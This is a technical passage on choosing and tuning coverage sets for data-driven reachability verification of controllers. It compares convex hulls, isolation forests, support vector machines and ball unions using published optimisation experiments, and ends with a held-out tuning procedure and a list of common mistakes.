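A brief search found no experiment that compares coverage sets inside reachability analysis. Existing work compares shapes for the reachable set instead. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, axis-aligned boxes were a major cause of the large over-approximation in early tools for neural controllers. The product of a zonotope of possible models and a zonotope of states is generally not a zonotope, so *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes instead, which can represent non-convex reachable sets. Huang and colleagues note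 that polynomial representations scale poorly with the number of states. These comparisons do not carry over to coverage sets, because over-approximating a coverage set is unsafe.

The closest evidence comes from static optimisation, where a solver looks for the input with the best predicted outcome and a constraint keeps that input near the data. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, compared six such constraints. They drew ten datasets of 1,000 noisy samples from each of seven test functions, which had 2 to 10 variables and known minima. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network to each dataset, which gave 210 problems. They then minimised each model's prediction with and without the constraints.

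Their best constraint uses an isolation forest, whose trees cut the space at random values of randomly chosen coordinates. It accepts a point only if the point lies more than a chosen number of cuts deep in every tree. The table shows the average share of the distance to the true minimum that each constraint closed and the average reduction in prediction error at the solution, both relative to using no constraint.

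| Constraint | Distance to true minimum closed | Prediction error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class support vector machine | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis ellipsoid | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Principal components | 21.3% | 23.3% |

The principal-components constraint limits only the distance from a flat subspace, so the solution can still be far from the data along that subspace. The hull's poor result is more surprising, because the samples came from normal distributions and had no notches or gaps. The hull probably did poorly because it includes the sparse edge of the cloud, where an optimiser tends to end up. When Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a hole cut in the data around the true minimum, the isolation forest gave the best solution in 14 of the 21 combinations of function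 and model, compared with 13 before.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a way to rank shapes. The noise had the same variance as the test function, so even a perfect model could explain only about half of the variation. No type of model explained more than 45% on average for any function. Shi and colleagues set most thresholds by rules of thumb. The ellipsoid's threshold assumes normally distributed data, and the data in this experiment were normally distributed. The nearest-neighbour constraint used only the top 10% of the samples by outcome, so it also steered the solver towards good results.

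Zhu and Burer built their 37,800 test problems on the same seven functions, with less noise. They varied the sample size, the noise, the model and the random seed, and drew the samples either uniformly or from a normal distribution. They solved each problem with a box, a convex hull, an isolation forest and their extended hull, which includes the recorded outputs. With normal samples, the extended hull had the smallest median prediction error on all seven functions, between 6% and 68% of the box's error. With uniform samples, it was best on six of the seven.

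The isolation forest lost its lead over the ordinary hull. Its median error was larger than the hull's on four functions with uniform samples and on five with normal samples. Its mean error was smaller than the hull's on four functions with normal samples, so the ranking also depends on whether one compares medians or means. Increasing the number of samples from 500 to 1,500 made little difference for any of the sets.

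A coverage set that reduces prediction error can still lead to a worse decision. In a pricing problem with two products, the extended hull reduced the median prediction error to 16% of the box's, but its optimal value was 10.8 times as far from the true one because it excluded good prices along with unreliable predictions. In verification, a strict coverage set can similarly cause false alarms.

The eight two-dimensional datasets of Schweidtmann and colleagues show more directly when gaps matter. For two separate circles, the hull led to a prediction error of 3.65 and the one-class support vector machine to 0.01. For a box with a hole, the errors were 1.65 and 0.70. But for two separate ovals, both errors were 0.13, because the optimum lay away from the gap. The hull also did about as well as the support vector machine on an oval and on one of the two solid boxes. An empty region does harm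 in optimisation only if the solver ends up in it, and in verification only if the reachable set enters it.

### What carries over to verification

An optimiser needs only one good point, so it can work with a set that excludes nearly everything else. Zhu and Burer also tested a function of 20 variables, with normal samples. The median error was 9% of the box's with the hull and 1% with the extended hull. But the hull of 1,500 standard normal samples in 20 dimensions contains at most about 18% of new samples, by the same argument that bounded the hull of samples from a ball. A reachable set that stayed entirely among typical data would therefore usually fail the containment test, even though the same hull worked well as a constraint.

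The computing times don't carry over either. With a neural network, Zhu and Burer's solver took a median of 0.23 seconds with the hull and 24 seconds with the isolation forest. Setting up the forest took about 40 seconds more. In 20 dimensions, one experiment with the forest could take more than 30 minutes, so they left the forest out. Shi and colleagues found the forest much faster than the support vector machine, which used nearly the full hour on all ten problems that paired a linear model with one function of four variables.

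The isolation forest, however, is one of the easiest sets to test for containment. Each tree divides the space into boxes, and a point is uncovered if it lies in a shallow box of any tree. The reachable set is therefore contained exactly when it meets none of the shallow boxes. If "shallow" means at most six cuts, a tree has at most 64 such boxes, so 100 trees require at most 6,400 linear programs. Each program checks whether any point of the reachable set satisfies the at most six inequalities that define a box. This test is exact, works for any convex reachable set in half-space form and for any zonotope, and needs no splitting.

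Checking containment in an isolation forest takes little compute, which makes the forest a candidate for data with notches in many dimensions. But this is of little use if the forest treats gaps in the data as covered, as it did in the four-squares test by Tebjou and colleagues. That forest averaged a point's depth over its trees. Shi and colleagues use a stricter rule, rejecting a point if even one tree places it at too shallow a depth. Engineers have to use their own data to measure how much empty space a particular forest accepts.

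Zhu and Burer write that they lack solid guidelines for choosing between such sets, even in optimisation. An engineer verifying a controller has even less evidence and should compare two or three candidate sets directly.

### Tuning on held-out data

Every shape has something to tune, if only the share of outliers to trim. Two measurements guide the choice: how much new data the set includes, and how much empty space it contains. Either one alone is easy to satisfy, with a huge box or a set of tiny balls. After putting the coordinates on a common scale, the engineer can proceed as follows:

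1. Divide the recorded trajectories into three groups, for fitting, tuning and a final check. Keep each trajectory whole.
2. Fit the coverage set to the first group. Measure the share of state-action pairs in the second group that it includes, and the share of trajectories that it includes from start to end.
3. For each pair in the second group, find the distance to the nearest sample in the first. Let h be the distance that 95% of the pairs stay within.
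4. Draw points uniformly from the coverage set, and measure the share that lie farther than h from every sample in the first group. Also record the largest distance found.
5. Change the parameter, and repeat steps 2 and 4.
6. Choose the smallest set that includes enough of the second group, then measure its inclusion on the third group.

The first step holds out whole trajectories because successive states lie close together. Suppose they are 0.01 apart and the balls have a radius of 0.05. If the engineer holds out single states at random, nearly every one has a neighbour from its own trajectory within the radius, so the measured inclusion is close to 100% even if each trajectory runs far from all the others.

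The share of complete trajectories that stay inside the set matters because the containment test has to pass at every step. If a set includes 98% of pairs and the misses are independent, it includes only 36% of 50-step trajectories in full. Misses often come in runs, so the share may be higher. If all 30 trajectories in the final group stay inside, the formula for calibration samples gives 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of new ones leave the set, assuming the trajectories are independent and come from the same distribution.

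The distance h adapts the emptiness check to the data. For 300 random samples in the L, ignoring the edges, h is about 0.1. By construction, about 5% of the L then counts as empty. At least 13% of the convex hull and at least 24% of the box also count as empty. A fixed distance of 0.01 would classify nearly all of every set as empty, as would a distance in 12 dimensions that would be reasonable in two.

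With these 300 samples, balls of radius 0.05 include about 54% of new points in the interior of the L, while a radius of 0.1 includes 96% and 0.15 includes 99.9%. Over the same radii, the share of the notch within reach of the balls grows from at most 10% to 19% and then 28%. A radius of 0.15 seems reasonable if the model's error bound allows it, because even a few holes in the interior can make a wide reachable set fail the coverage check.

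Uniform sampling is easy for a box but harder for other shapes. Averaging all the samples with random weights gives points in their hull, but most lie near the mean. For the L, the mean (0.83, 0.83) is well inside the data, so the check would find almost no empty space. In few dimensions, the engineer can draw points from a bounding box and keep those in the set, but in many dimensions nearly all the points would miss a thin set. If the set is convex, the engineer can instead start at a point inside it, draw a random line through that point, jump to a random point on the part of the line inside the set, and repeat many times. For a union of equal-sized balls, the engineer can pick a random ball and a random point in it, then keep the point with probability 1/n, where n is the number of balls that contain it.

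The emptiness check averages over the whole set, so it can miss a small empty region where the reachable set may lie. If none of 1,000 independent uniform points falls in an empty region, up to about 0.3% of the set may still be empty, at 95% confidence. The largest distance found in step 4 therefore matters as much as the average. In the hull of the L, that distance occurs at (1.5, 1.5), the deepest part of the notch that the hull includes.

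In a one-class support vector machine with the kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), a larger γ shortens each sample's range of influence and makes the boundary more intricate. Schweidtmann and colleagues print this kernel but write that a large γ makes the boundary too simple. An engineer who follows their text would move γ in the wrong direction, and steps 2 and 4 would reveal the mistake.

Finally, trying two controllers is a useful check on the whole test. For the strip around u = −0.5x, the controller u = −0.5x should pass and u = +0.5x should fail. If u = −0.5x fails, the coverage set is too small or the reachable set is too loose. If u = +0.5x passes, the coverage set includes too much or the test contains a mistake.

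### Typical mistakes

The following mistakes can make the containment test pass when it should fail:

- building the coverage set from separate ranges of states and actions
- testing a few simulated points, or asking only whether the two sets intersect
- padding the set or marking neighbouring cells without a bound on the model's error
- keeping a faulty recording that stretches the set
- measuring emptiness with points that crowd around the mean
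- counting a solver's time-out as a pass.

Other mistakes cause false alarms:

- bounding states and actions separately when computing the reachable set
- trimming rare samples that are valid
- holding out single states, which makes a radius that is too small look sufficient
- dividing continuous data into clusters that do not overlap
- using a polynomial of such high degree that the set shrinks to islands around the samples.

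Poor scaling of the axes can cause either kind of error, because it makes the balls too long in some directions and too short in others.

After a failed test, an engineer may be tempted to enlarge the coverage set until the controller passes. This is a mistake because the set's size then depends on the controller under test instead of the data. A tighter reachable set can remove a false alarm, but if the system can actually leave the coverage set, the engineer needs to collect data where it exits and retrain the model, or use a different controller.
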